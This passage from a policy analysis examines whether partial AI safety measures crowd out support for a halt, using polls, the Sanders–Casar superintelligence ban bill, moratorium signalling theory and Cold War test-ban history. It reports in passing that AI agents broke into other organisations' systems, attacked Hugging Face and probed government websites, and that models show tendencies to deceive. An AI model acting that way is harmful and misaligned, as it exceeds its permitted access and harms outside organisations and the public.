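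| 25 September | After Trump meets President Xi Jinping, the United States announces a dialogue with China on AI. |
| 29 September | Trump and six technology companies sign the White House Accord. |
| 3 November | Democrats win majorities in Congress. |
| 30 November | Amodei outlines a law with a speed limit on self-improvement, and OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may exceed people. |

Neither the White House Accord nor the dialogue with China slows AI by itself. In the Accord, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google promised to follow voluntary safety principles, such as working with independent auditors who check whether AI systems do what their designers intended. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* notes that the Accord states no consequences for a company that doesn't comply. The US and China agreed to keep talking, and according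 to Axios, they will also have a channel for AI incidents, which a halt could use.

Neither measure replaced a halt that Trump would otherwise have supported. A week before the Accord, he told the UN, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He may have meant AI in general, because in the same speech he announced that government documents would replace the word "artificial" with "super".

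### Polls before and after

In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, just after the Accord, 62% of registered voters said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, about the same share as in August 2025. So voters were not noticeably less afraid after the Accord than a year earlier, but their fear could have risen after the attack on Hugging Face and then fallen again. People can also fear AI without wanting to halt it.

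The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast hardly changed either. It was 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 65% around the start of June, according to YouGov (2026). In September it was 64% in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The pollsters worded their questions slightly differently.

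The attack on Hugging Face came between the second and third of these polls, and it doesn't seem to have persuaded many more people that AI is moving too fast. This somewhat weakens the case that frightening incidents will create demand for a halt, though people who were already worried may have become more so. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, reports rising concern, and YouGov found growing worry in Britain that month too.

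Four polls asked more directly about pausing or stopping. Common Dreams reported two of them in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* and *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the third, and UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* reports the fourth, which was conducted for CNBC.

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
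|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, published 9 September | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Politico, published 16 September | Pausing development of more advanced models, or continuing | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| CBS News, 16–18 September | Whether AI should slow down or stop | Most want it slower; very few want it stopped completely |
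| CNBC, 14–18 October | Pausing until Congress adopts safety rules, or continuing so as not to fall behind China | 52% pause, 32% continue |

Support for a pause was four points higher in the CNBC poll, taken after the Accord, than in the Politico poll taken before it, which gives no sign of crowding out. But the Data for Progress and Politico results came out a week apart and differ by 20 points, presumably because the polls asked different questions of different groups. Differences that large could easily hide a fall of 8 to 19 points, the range found in the 2019 experiments on carbon taxes and pensions.

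Majority support for a ban also predates the measures of 2026. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported a September 2023 poll in which 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Three years of company safety policies and transparency laws have not obviously removed that majority, though nobody can say how large it would be without them.

The CBS result is the most awkward for people who want a halt. Respondents hoped for medical discoveries and thought the United States had to compete with China, so they chose to slow AI down rather than stop it. Some people who told Politico they wanted a pause might have preferred a slowdown if Politico had offered one. Respondents in the CBS poll had also heard several days of news about Amodei's call for pacing, which gave them a milder option to consider. Support for stopping AI probably depends on which milder options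 people have in mind.

Partial measures could also reduce support for a halt by seeming to meet the condition for ending it. The CNBC question offered a pause until Congress adopted safety rules, so people who chose the pause might consider the matter settled after Congress passed even a weak law.

The Accord didn't satisfy voters. Days after Trump announced it, 57% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said his administration wasn't taking the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia, including 61% of Republicans, wanted the government to regulate AI more instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. One of them, Alvanetta Alexander, a nurse, told the newspaper that companies that regulate themselves mostly do so in their own interest. Neither poll measured how many people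 had heard of the Accord, so some respondents may not have known about it.

### Lawmakers and campaigners

On the night Amodei published his second essay, Casar replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Common Dreams reports that he went on to call for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. The demand for a ban did not start as a reaction to Amodei's partial proposal, because it came first. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates the bill to 3 September, nine days before Amodei first called for pacing. Sanders's office justified the bill by the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. Those incidents also helped prompt Amodei's first essay, so they may explain both proposals.

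Pacing and earlier company promises gave Sanders new arguments for a ban he already wanted, since he could now quote the companies' own warnings and attack their remedy. His office pointed out that AI companies had said they would pause if their technology became too hard to control, and accused them of taking no meaningful steps to do so. When he introduced the bill on 23 September, he said that people racing towards a cliff "don't just ease up on the gas pedal", according to a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

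The bill doesn't seem to have gained more sponsors in Congress. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names only Sanders and Casar as sponsors, and Casar's post of 30 November still described it as theirs. It did gain support inside AI companies, where the current employees who endorsed it included a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The employees' letter in July had asked only for the option of slowing down. Anyone could check how many of the bill's supporters had signed that letter first. If many had, that would fit the foot-in-the-door effect, although people who already wanted a ban would have had reason to sign both.

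Others found voluntary pacing inadequate but didn't ask for a halt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wanted the state to enforce safety rules because he expected evaluators who worked inside AI companies to end up applying for jobs there. In response to the summer's incidents, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and testing, which is close to the conditional pause in the CNBC poll.

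After the UN meetings, Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted every country to go further and halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement. He also asked for licensing and for criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm. The institute had already called for a pause in 2023, but his response shows at least that pacing didn't satisfy it.

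Governments showed more interest in pacing than in a halt. Guterres used Amodei's word ten days after the first essay, and the declaration by 22 countries was about keeping AI under human control. None of these governments appears to have demanded a global halt beforehand, so there was no such demand for pacing to displace.

### A minister who says Britain already has a ban

The most direct evidence of substitution comes from Britain. At the Labour Party's conference in September, when Sobel's bill had been before Parliament for less than a month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country had already effectively banned superintelligence. According to *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), he argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there, so he would not "do a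 bill for the sake of doing a bill".

Lawyers told Breese that Narayan was wrong about the law. John Buyers of the firm CMS said Narayan was "overstating the position". A company may train a model on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies other material without permission, the owners can sue, but it is unlikely to be committing a crime. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing knew of no leading British case on training AI with copyrighted material. The closest was Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, but Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

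The government is trying to end Britain's shortage of data centres, so the shortage is unlikely to last and is a poor substitute for a prohibition. Narayan put the country's capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts and said he wanted more by 2030 so that Britain could build some AI of its own. His department had estimated 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024, and forecasts for 2030 range from 3.3 to 6.3 gigawatts.

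Narayan cited existing law as a reason not to pass a stricter one, as critics of partial measures expect ministers to do. But Parliament didn't write copyright law to slow AI, and he could still use it as an excuse. Ministers would therefore have excuses even if campaigners refused to support a licensing law, though licensing would give them a more convincing one. Narayan might have opposed Sobel's bill whatever the law said, because he wants frontier AI built in Britain.

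His claim may even help the bill's supporters, because if Britain has already effectively banned superintelligence, Parliament would give up little by saying so in a statute. Sobel's bill would also oblige the government to seek an international ban, which copyright law does not.

### Opposition to data centres

Campaigns against data centres have much wider support than campaigns against superintelligence, and a local ban might unite them. But the polls so far suggest that people mostly object to the buildings themselves. In the Georgia poll, 61% of voters opposed more data centres, and opponents' main concerns were the environment, local quality of life, and water and electricity use.

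A national poll from October is consistent with this. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres, while 33% saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction. Even if everyone who saw that risk opposed data centres, they would make up only about half of the opponents.

In the CNBC poll, 63% of voters opposed a data centre within 10 miles of their home, and 52% wanted a pause. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 40% opposed a nearby data centre but only 27% wanted a pause. Supporters of a halt could therefore use local campaigns against data centres to meet conservatives they would otherwise struggle to reach.

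But governments and companies could satisfy many of these opponents without slowing AI. Trump has suggested that developers pay compensation to communities and supply their own electricity. A developer could also build in another county. If opponents then stopped campaigning, their efforts would have left AI development largely unchanged. Michael Fleming, a Democrat in Douglasville, Georgia, already supports new data centres as long as regulation protects the community.

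None of these polls compared places that had banned data centres with places that hadn't, so they can't show whether a ban increases or reduces demand for a halt. Georgia would be a good place to find out, because Coweta County and some others temporarily stopped accepting applications for data centres in 2025. Researchers could ask residents of those counties, and of similar counties nearby without bans, whether they want a pause on AI development itself.

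### What data from 2027 could add

The measures of 2026 came too close to each other and to other news for anyone to separate their effects. The AI Incident Database had recorded more than 260 incidents by mid-October. News that OpenAI's agents had targeted US government websites broke four days before the Accord. A similar report about a Canadian government site appeared two days after it, while Reuters and Ipsos were still interviewing voters. If the Accord lowered support for a halt by five points and the incidents raised it by five, the polls would show no change. The election campaign was also under way, and no country had the same incidents without the measures.

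Pollsters could learn more in 2027 by repeating their questions word for word. If CNBC asked 1,000 voters about a pause again, a change of more than about 4.4 points would be statistically significant at the 5% level, which is precise enough to detect crowding out as large as in the 2019 experiments. If Congress passes a law on frontier models, the best times to ask would be just before and just after it passes. CNBC should also ask whether people would still want a pause with the new rules in place.

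The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has asked the same question twice, apparently about whether there is too little government regulation of AI. In February and March, 65% of respondents answered "too little", and in June and July 68% did, a difference small enough to be chance. Both rounds came before Amodei's essays and the Accord. A sharp fall in a third round would suggest that people had been reassured, but it wouldn't show what they thought about a halt.

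Congress offers a test based on what politicians do. The Sanders–Casar bill expires when the new Congress meets in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and its supporters will have to sign up again. If Congress then passed a weaker law, and members who voted for it became more likely than before to sponsor the ban, that would favour the stepping-stone view. If former sponsors of the ban instead withdrew, citing the new law, that would be clearer evidence of substitution than anything from 2026.

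Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use it to develop a "new global code" for AI. Once there is a code, other governments may cite it when asked to negotiate binding limits, as Narayan cited copyright law. They may also use the G20 meetings to begin those negotiations. Official replies to such requests would be worth collecting from the start, because a minister's stated reason for refusing is easier to find than a voter's reason for losing interest.

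## National moratoria adopted alone: a signal to rivals or a gain for them

If the United States paused frontier AI development alone, China might decide that it could safely pause too, and the moratorium would be a step toward a global halt. But China might instead use the time to catch up. That would set back efforts to reach a global halt, because other governments would conclude that a country that pauses loses the race.

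In Carlsmith's two-country example, a country that cares only about survival should hold back if it sees more than a 20% chance that its rival will too. One country's moratorium can help by raising its rival's estimate above 20%, provided it does so before the country loses its lead.

### Why the price of an act matters

A costly signal is evidence of intent because a government without that intent is less likely to send it. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 10% chance that the American government sincerely wants a halt, and then it adopts a pause. If 90% of sincere governments and 20% of insincere ones would adopt such a pause, then out of 100 possible governments, 9 sincere and 18 insincere ones would pause, and the chance that this one is sincere rises to about 33%. If the pause requires so little sacrifice that 80% of insincere governments would adopt it, 9 sincere and 72 insincere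 ones would pause, and the chance rises only to about 11%.

A rival can still doubt a government's pause even when it requires a large sacrifice. The government may be continuing in secret, perhaps in a military laboratory. It may plan to start again as soon as its rival relaxes, which is easy while it keeps its chips, staff and models. Or it may have stopped because it was losing anyway and wants the leader to stop too. This last doubt applies less to the United States, which is ahead, than to China, which is second.

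Two theories describe how rivals can build trust despite such doubts. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed one in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction". A country announces a small concession in advance, invites its rival to reciprocate without demanding it, and carries out the concession on schedule whatever the rival says. The concession has to be easy to check and must leave the country able to defend itself. If the rival reciprocates, the country makes a larger concession next. If the rival takes advantage, the country responds firmly, but only enough to undo the rival's gain.

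Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, modelled the problem mathematically in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). Each of two states is either trustworthy, meaning that it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other, or untrustworthy, and neither knows which the other is. They play one round for a small stake and then another for a larger one. Cooperating in the first round is evidence of trustworthiness only if the first stake is large enough to deter an untrustworthy state from cooperating and small enough for a trustworthy one to risk.

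Suppose a sincere government would give up as much as ten months of its lead to get a halt, while an insincere one would give up at most four to trick its rival into relaxing. A three-month pause would not show that a government is sincere, since either kind would adopt it. Only a sincere government would adopt a pause of four to ten months, and neither would adopt a longer one. By this reasoning, Osgood's first steps may be too small to persuade anyone, though they might still start a conversation.

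### What happened when one country stopped first

Four episodes from the Cold War and its end come closest to a national AI moratorium.

| Restraint | Who reciprocated | Who broke it or took advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet halt to nuclear testing, March 1958 | The United States and Britain, seven months later | The Soviet Union resumed openly in 1961 after preparing in secret |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87 | Nobody | The United States went on testing, openly |
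| US test moratorium, 1992 | Russia and France had already stopped; France later resumed for a time | China went on testing until 1996, openly |
| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Britain had already ended its offensive programme; the Soviet Union promised to in a treaty | The Soviet Union expanded its programme in secret |

In 1958 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons just after finishing a large series of tests and just before the Americans were to begin one. American officials suspected a trick and went ahead with their tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn. By early November the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had all stopped, and none of them openly tested a weapon for almost three years. During that time, American scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, which their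 government didn't count as tests.

In July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that testing would resume. The first explosion came on 1 September, and more than 50 followed in about two months. The United States answered with an underground test within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a full series in the atmosphere. Secret Soviet preparation, followed by testing at full speed, was therefore a greater danger than secret Soviet tests. An AI moratorium that left every large data centre ready to train models would create the same danger.

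Mikhail Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He extended it several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests, and ended it in February 1987. The Reagan administration argued that the Soviet Union had already completed the tests it needed, and that the United States had to keep testing for its own weapons. On Kydd's theory, the moratorium was too small a concession to be convincing. Kydd argues that Western leaders came to trust Gorbachev after larger ones, such as the deep cuts in Soviet conventional forces that he announced in December 1988.

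The Soviet moratorium failed to persuade the United States to stop testing, but it did make a ban easier to verify. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American seismologists, working for a private environmental group, set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. The Soviet government had resisted that kind of inspection for decades.

Osgood's scheme fits the early 1990s better. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons and asked Moscow to do the same. Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar withdrawals and a one-year halt to testing. France halted its own tests in April 1992. That October Bush reluctantly signed a law that suspended American tests for nine months, and President Clinton later extended the suspension. China tested seven more times and France six before both stopped in 1996. But the Cold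 War was ending, so the two sides may have trusted each other enough to disarm even without Bush's first move. The United States had also carried out more than 1,000 tests by then, against a few dozen by China. It could let China continue for four years and keep its advantage, but a country with a seven-month lead in AI would have much less room to let a rival continue.

Biological weapons are the hardest case for supporters of acting first. Richard Nixon gave them up in November 1969 without asking for anything in return, and the army destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Nixon had given up little, because he could still threaten a nuclear reply to a biological attack. Some Soviet officials also thought he was lying. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in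 *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that American intelligence had contradicted Nixon's public signal by using double agents to persuade Moscow that the programme was continuing.

Renouncing biological weapons could still have been right for the United States. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the Nixon administration, argued that American research was showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A country that leads in a technology also shows others how to develop it, which matters for AI as well.

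These cases suggest that acting first works when it requires a real sacrifice, the rival can see it, and the rival's leaders already want something similar. They give little reason to expect a moratorium to change the mind of a government that wants to win. They also concern weapons, which earn no money, whereas an AI company can win customers from a rival that has paused.

### Measuring leakage

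Leakage is the rise in rivals' activity that a restraint causes, divided by the fall in activity at home. If a moratorium leads American developers to do 100 fewer units of frontier training and foreign developers to do 30 more, leakage is 30% and total training falls by 70 units. At 100% leakage, training moves abroad and the total doesn't fall. Growth that would have happened anyway doesn't count. If Chinese training rises by 50 units during the American moratorium but would have risen by 20 without it, leakage is still 30%.

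Nobody appears to have measured leakage for AI. Economists have studied it for climate policy, where factories may move to countries where emitting costs less. Branger and Quirion (2014), in a meta-analysis of economic models, found estimates mostly between 5% and 25%, with an average of 14%. AI could well differ, because models are easier to move across borders than steel and the first country to build a dominant system might gain far more than an ordinary exporter.

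Work can move through four channels, and different policies limit each of them.

| Channel | How work moves abroad | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers sell foreign developers the chips that American ones no longer want | Export controls, or making fewer chips |
| Researchers | People who want to build frontier models take jobs in countries without a pause | Well-paid safety research at home |
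| Customers | Buyers switch to foreign models that keep improving | Keeping existing American models on sale; restrictions on foreign ones |
| Investment | Money goes into foreign laboratories, or American companies build abroad | Applying the law to American companies wherever they train |

Chips are the easiest channel to control, since a handful of companies make them. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. The export clause partly answers the complaint by Leahy and Alfour that banning data centres is unilateral disarmament, because it would keep surplus chips out of unregulated countries and give those countries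 a reason to regulate. But American companies could still put their money into better algorithms.

A country that adopts a moratorium alone may lose researchers to its rivals. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States. Many have settled, and might be satisfied with safety research or work on existing models. But the effect could be large even if only a few moved, because they could take a laboratory's best methods with them.

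Customers would probably leave slowly, because a business could keep using its American model during a pause and would look elsewhere only once a foreign model was clearly better. The loss of customers would therefore depend on how long the pause lasted compared with the American lead.

### When slowing the leader slows its rivals

Rivals also learn from the leader. Chinese developers read American papers and can train their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Westover compares such progress to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. He infers that the American lead is larger than the several months it appears to be, because China would advance more slowly with nobody to follow.

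Leakage can then be negative. Suppose the four channels add 30 units to foreign activity, but rivals lose 40 units of progress because American companies release nothing new to copy. The net change abroad is −10 units, and leakage is −10%.

The size of the lead limits how long a pause can safely last. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes President Trump telling the UN in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot". The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

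A rival that started seven months behind and kept up the frontier's old pace would catch up seven months into an American pause. It would take 5.4 months if leakage made it 30% faster, and 14 months if the loss of new models to copy halved its speed. But the rival could go on copying the models that American companies had already released, so it would slow down mainly toward the end, as it ran out of things to copy. Its dependence on copying would therefore do more to stop it from overtaking than from catching up.

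Theft of an unreleased model would do more damage during a pause, because it would give the rival something new to copy after all.

### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese leaders talk about AI risk more readily than Trump does. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody can safely accelerate without working brakes. In April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brings unprecedented risks and opportunities. In July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation and warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

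These statements are ambiguous. Ding's brakes might be a reason to slow down or, as in his own comparison, what makes it possible to go faster. Li was objecting at least partly to American chip controls. Beijing has also told its officials and companies to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030, a goal that doesn't require superintelligence but would benefit from better models. No Chinese official seems to have promised to match an American moratorium or explained what China would need to see before joining one.

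All this puts China's government somewhere between dismissing the danger as imaginary and waiting for a partner. If its leaders are sincere about risk, they might be receptive to a visible American pause. If they mainly want access to chips, they would have more reason to bargain over export controls than over training limits.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill closest to a national moratorium would temporarily pause AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The article also lists Yassamin Ansari among the original House sponsors, so the bill had slightly wider backing in Congress than early reports suggested. Both versions were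 still in committee by early November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

The **temporary pause** would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold each year. Companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they hadn't already released. If the law made no exception for repairs, a company couldn't retrain a released model to correct a dangerous fault.

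Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would begin at once. After it ended, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

The **permanent ban** would cover systems that outperform people in most fields, and those able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The summary that Sanders and Casar published first also included systems that merely match human abilities, but the bill leaves these out, which gives companies more room. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include the abilities to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction and modify their own functions. Existing models have shown some tendency to deceive, so this clause could cover far more systems than the word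 "superintelligence" implies, depending on how strong an ability has to be to count.

Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds that the government could dissolve an offending company and confiscate its assets, and that other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Penalties like these would ease a rival's first doubt, because few executives would risk prison to run a secret project. They would do less to rule out a secret project run by the government.

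The clause on other countries would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordination with allies, and measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere, according to the release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate. The new department would work on this with the State Department. HK01 says the clause may imply restrictions on countries that keep developing such systems outside an agreement.

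But neither the pause nor the ban depends on what other countries do. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, but he replied that no other industry gets to choose its own level of risk. That is a good reason to regulate companies, but it doesn't address the worry about China.

As a signal, the pause would demand a sacrifice from its first day, and Congress would have to pass another law to cancel it. But it would be weakened by its end date, because it would end when the United States had built a department, whether or not China had slowed down. The Chinese government could do nothing to extend the pause, and would only have to wait if it wanted to catch up. The end would also depend on the president, who could shorten the pause by filling posts quickly or prolong it by leaving them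 empty. The permanent ban doesn't have this weakness, but it demands little sacrifice until a company can build what it forbids.

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but didn't endorse the ban. He wanted a "more measured approach", and had earlier called for an enforceable, verifiable agreement between Trump and Xi. The Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass in the previous Congress. The new Congress is more favourable, though Trump could veto any bill it passes.

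### When companies paused in 2026

Several AI companies paused some of their work in 2026 while their competitors watched, which offers a small-scale test of a moratorium adopted alone. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

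Anthropic had reason to pause whatever OpenAI did, because its own models had also broken into other organisations' systems, though its pause could look like a reply to OpenAI's. Both companies paused to contain a danger, and neither asked its rivals to follow.

In late September OpenAI went further and paused the training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, within days. Google must have trained the model earlier, so the announcement doesn't show that it exploited the pause. But no competitor seems to have announced a matching pause. Mark Zuckerberg had already suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security.

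Companies did follow one another when doing so required little sacrifice. Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators almost as soon as Amodei made it. When Anthropic later delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, OpenAI published a proposal for future limits but doesn't seem to have matched the delay. Osgood would have expected the first exchange to lead to larger ones. There is little sign of that so far, though a few months is a short time to test it.

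Promises to pause also spread more easily than actual pauses. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, notes that Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. By 2025, OpenAI and Meta had made comparable promises.

Anthropic withdrew its pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

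Anthropic's retreat supports Westover's view that a promise to stop later proves little. It also illustrates the risk of making restraint depend on a lead. If three companies will each pause only when well ahead, none will pause when they are level. The same would be true of countries. But a government, unlike a company, can make all its own companies stop together, block chip exports and negotiate treaties, so the retreat doesn't show that a national moratorium would collapse.

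### Pauses that lapse unless others join

Hassabis isn't the only AI leader who says he would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, quotes Amodei saying in February, the month Anthropic dropped its pledge, that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Everyone could make such statements and still wait forever for the others. A conditional moratorium turns them into a commitment by stating who must do what, and by when.

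One kind of conditional moratorium takes effect only after enough countries have joined, as ControlAI prefers. No country loses its lead by signing, but signing early is weak evidence of commitment, because a country gives up nothing until enough others sign. Another kind starts at once and lapses unless others join by a deadline, as in the first step of Aguirre's plan. The country that pauses first gives up some progress, but the deadline limits the loss, and a rival can keep the pause going by joining.

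The deadline has to come before the lead runs out. If China is seven months behind and advances at the frontier's old pace, an American pause with a three-month deadline would leave a lead of four months, and a six-month deadline would leave a lead of one month. In the earlier made-up example, a pause had to last more than four months to persuade anyone. A pause of between four and six months would then be persuasive and still keep the American lead, but if the true gap were four months, no pause would do both. Limits on chip exports and better security could widen that range. Showing inspectors what has stopped could also widen it, by making a shorter pause more persuasive.

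A second problem with a lapse clause is that the threat to resume has to be believable. In Carlsmith's example, resuming makes sense if the rival rushes, because it lowers the risk of extinction from 60% to 50%. A government that thought superintelligence equally deadly whoever built it would gain nothing by resuming, so a rival that didn't share that fear could ignore the deadline. The governments that most fear superintelligence are therefore the least able to use this kind of clause. They might do better to threaten something that doesn't endanger them, such as tighter chip controls.

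Governments also find it hard to let deadlines expire. Gorbachev kept extending his moratorium without getting what he had asked for. The American law of 1992 allowed testing to resume after September 1996 if another country tested. China and France both tested before that date, and the United States did not resume testing. This restraint did no harm in 1993, but a rival country developing AI that expected repeated extensions could open negotiations, drag them out, and keep training models.

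An unconditional moratorium avoids this bargaining and is simpler to explain to voters. It makes most sense for a country that has a large lead, or one that thinks the danger is so great that losing the race hardly matters. A country that is only months ahead and unsure of its rival seems better off with a pause that starts at once, invites inspection, and ends on a published date unless the rival joins.

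### How to find out

Comparing American and Chinese models wouldn't reveal much about a short pause, because the estimated gap between them has varied by ten months since 2023 without any moratorium. A three-month American pause would cut a seven-month gap to four if China continued at full speed, and a fall to only six would suggest that China had slowed, but a change of two or three months could be unrelated to the pause. Researchers would do better to record what foreign developers buy and whom they hire. Before the pause began, they could publish forecasts of Chinese chip purchases, new data-centre capacity and recruitment from American laboratories. Any excess over the forecasts would give a rough measure of leakage.

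The companies could run a smaller test sooner. Evaluators working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI could record how much computation each company used for training in the weeks before and after the other announced a pause. They could publish only the percentage change, which would protect most secrets. If OpenAI's training usually increased when Anthropic paused, the case for acting alone would look weaker, at least for companies.

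A rival's beliefs are harder to measure, but officials can ask about them. American negotiators could find out which acts China would accept as proof of restraint, and the United States could then carry out one that required a real sacrifice. For example, it could start no new training runs above 10²⁶ operations for 90 days and admit Chinese inspectors to two data centres. An equivalent Chinese step within that period would be the best evidence yet that one country's restraint can lead another to follow. If Chinese companies instead bought far more chips than forecast and Beijing offered only talks, supporters of a halt would have a strong reason to make the next pause conditional from the start.

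## What earlier partial limits on weapons, whaling and biology led to

If China answered an American pause with its own, their first agreement might cover only part of AI development. Governments have often limited part of a dangerous activity and left the rest alone. Complete bans followed some of these limits but not others, and historians still argue about how much the limits affected the outcome.

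The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the best precedent for people who expect partial limits to replace a halt. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but could still test underground.

### How a full test ban became a partial one

The three countries had wanted a complete ban. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, use declassified American documents to follow the talks on one, which opened in October 1958 and stalled over inspections. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but couldn't always tell it from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. They asked for 20 visits a year, then 8 to 10, and President Kennedy was willing to consider 5, but Khrushchev offered 2 or 3.

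Part of this disagreement rested on a mistake. After a series of underground tests in 1958, American analysts announced that explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than experts had thought. The analysts had overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, but their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. With better figures, the United States might have settled for fewer inspection visits. This is a reason to work on verification early and openly.

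Officials who wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons were among the first to suggest a test ban with an exception for underground tests. Edward Teller, who ran one of the American weapons laboratories, sought this exception in 1958. John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed it early in 1959, but the secretary of state told him it was politically impossible. By 1963 it was the only version the American, British and Soviet governments could agree on. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff could probably have blocked the treaty in the Senate, but they approved it on condition that the government keep testing and improve its monitoring.

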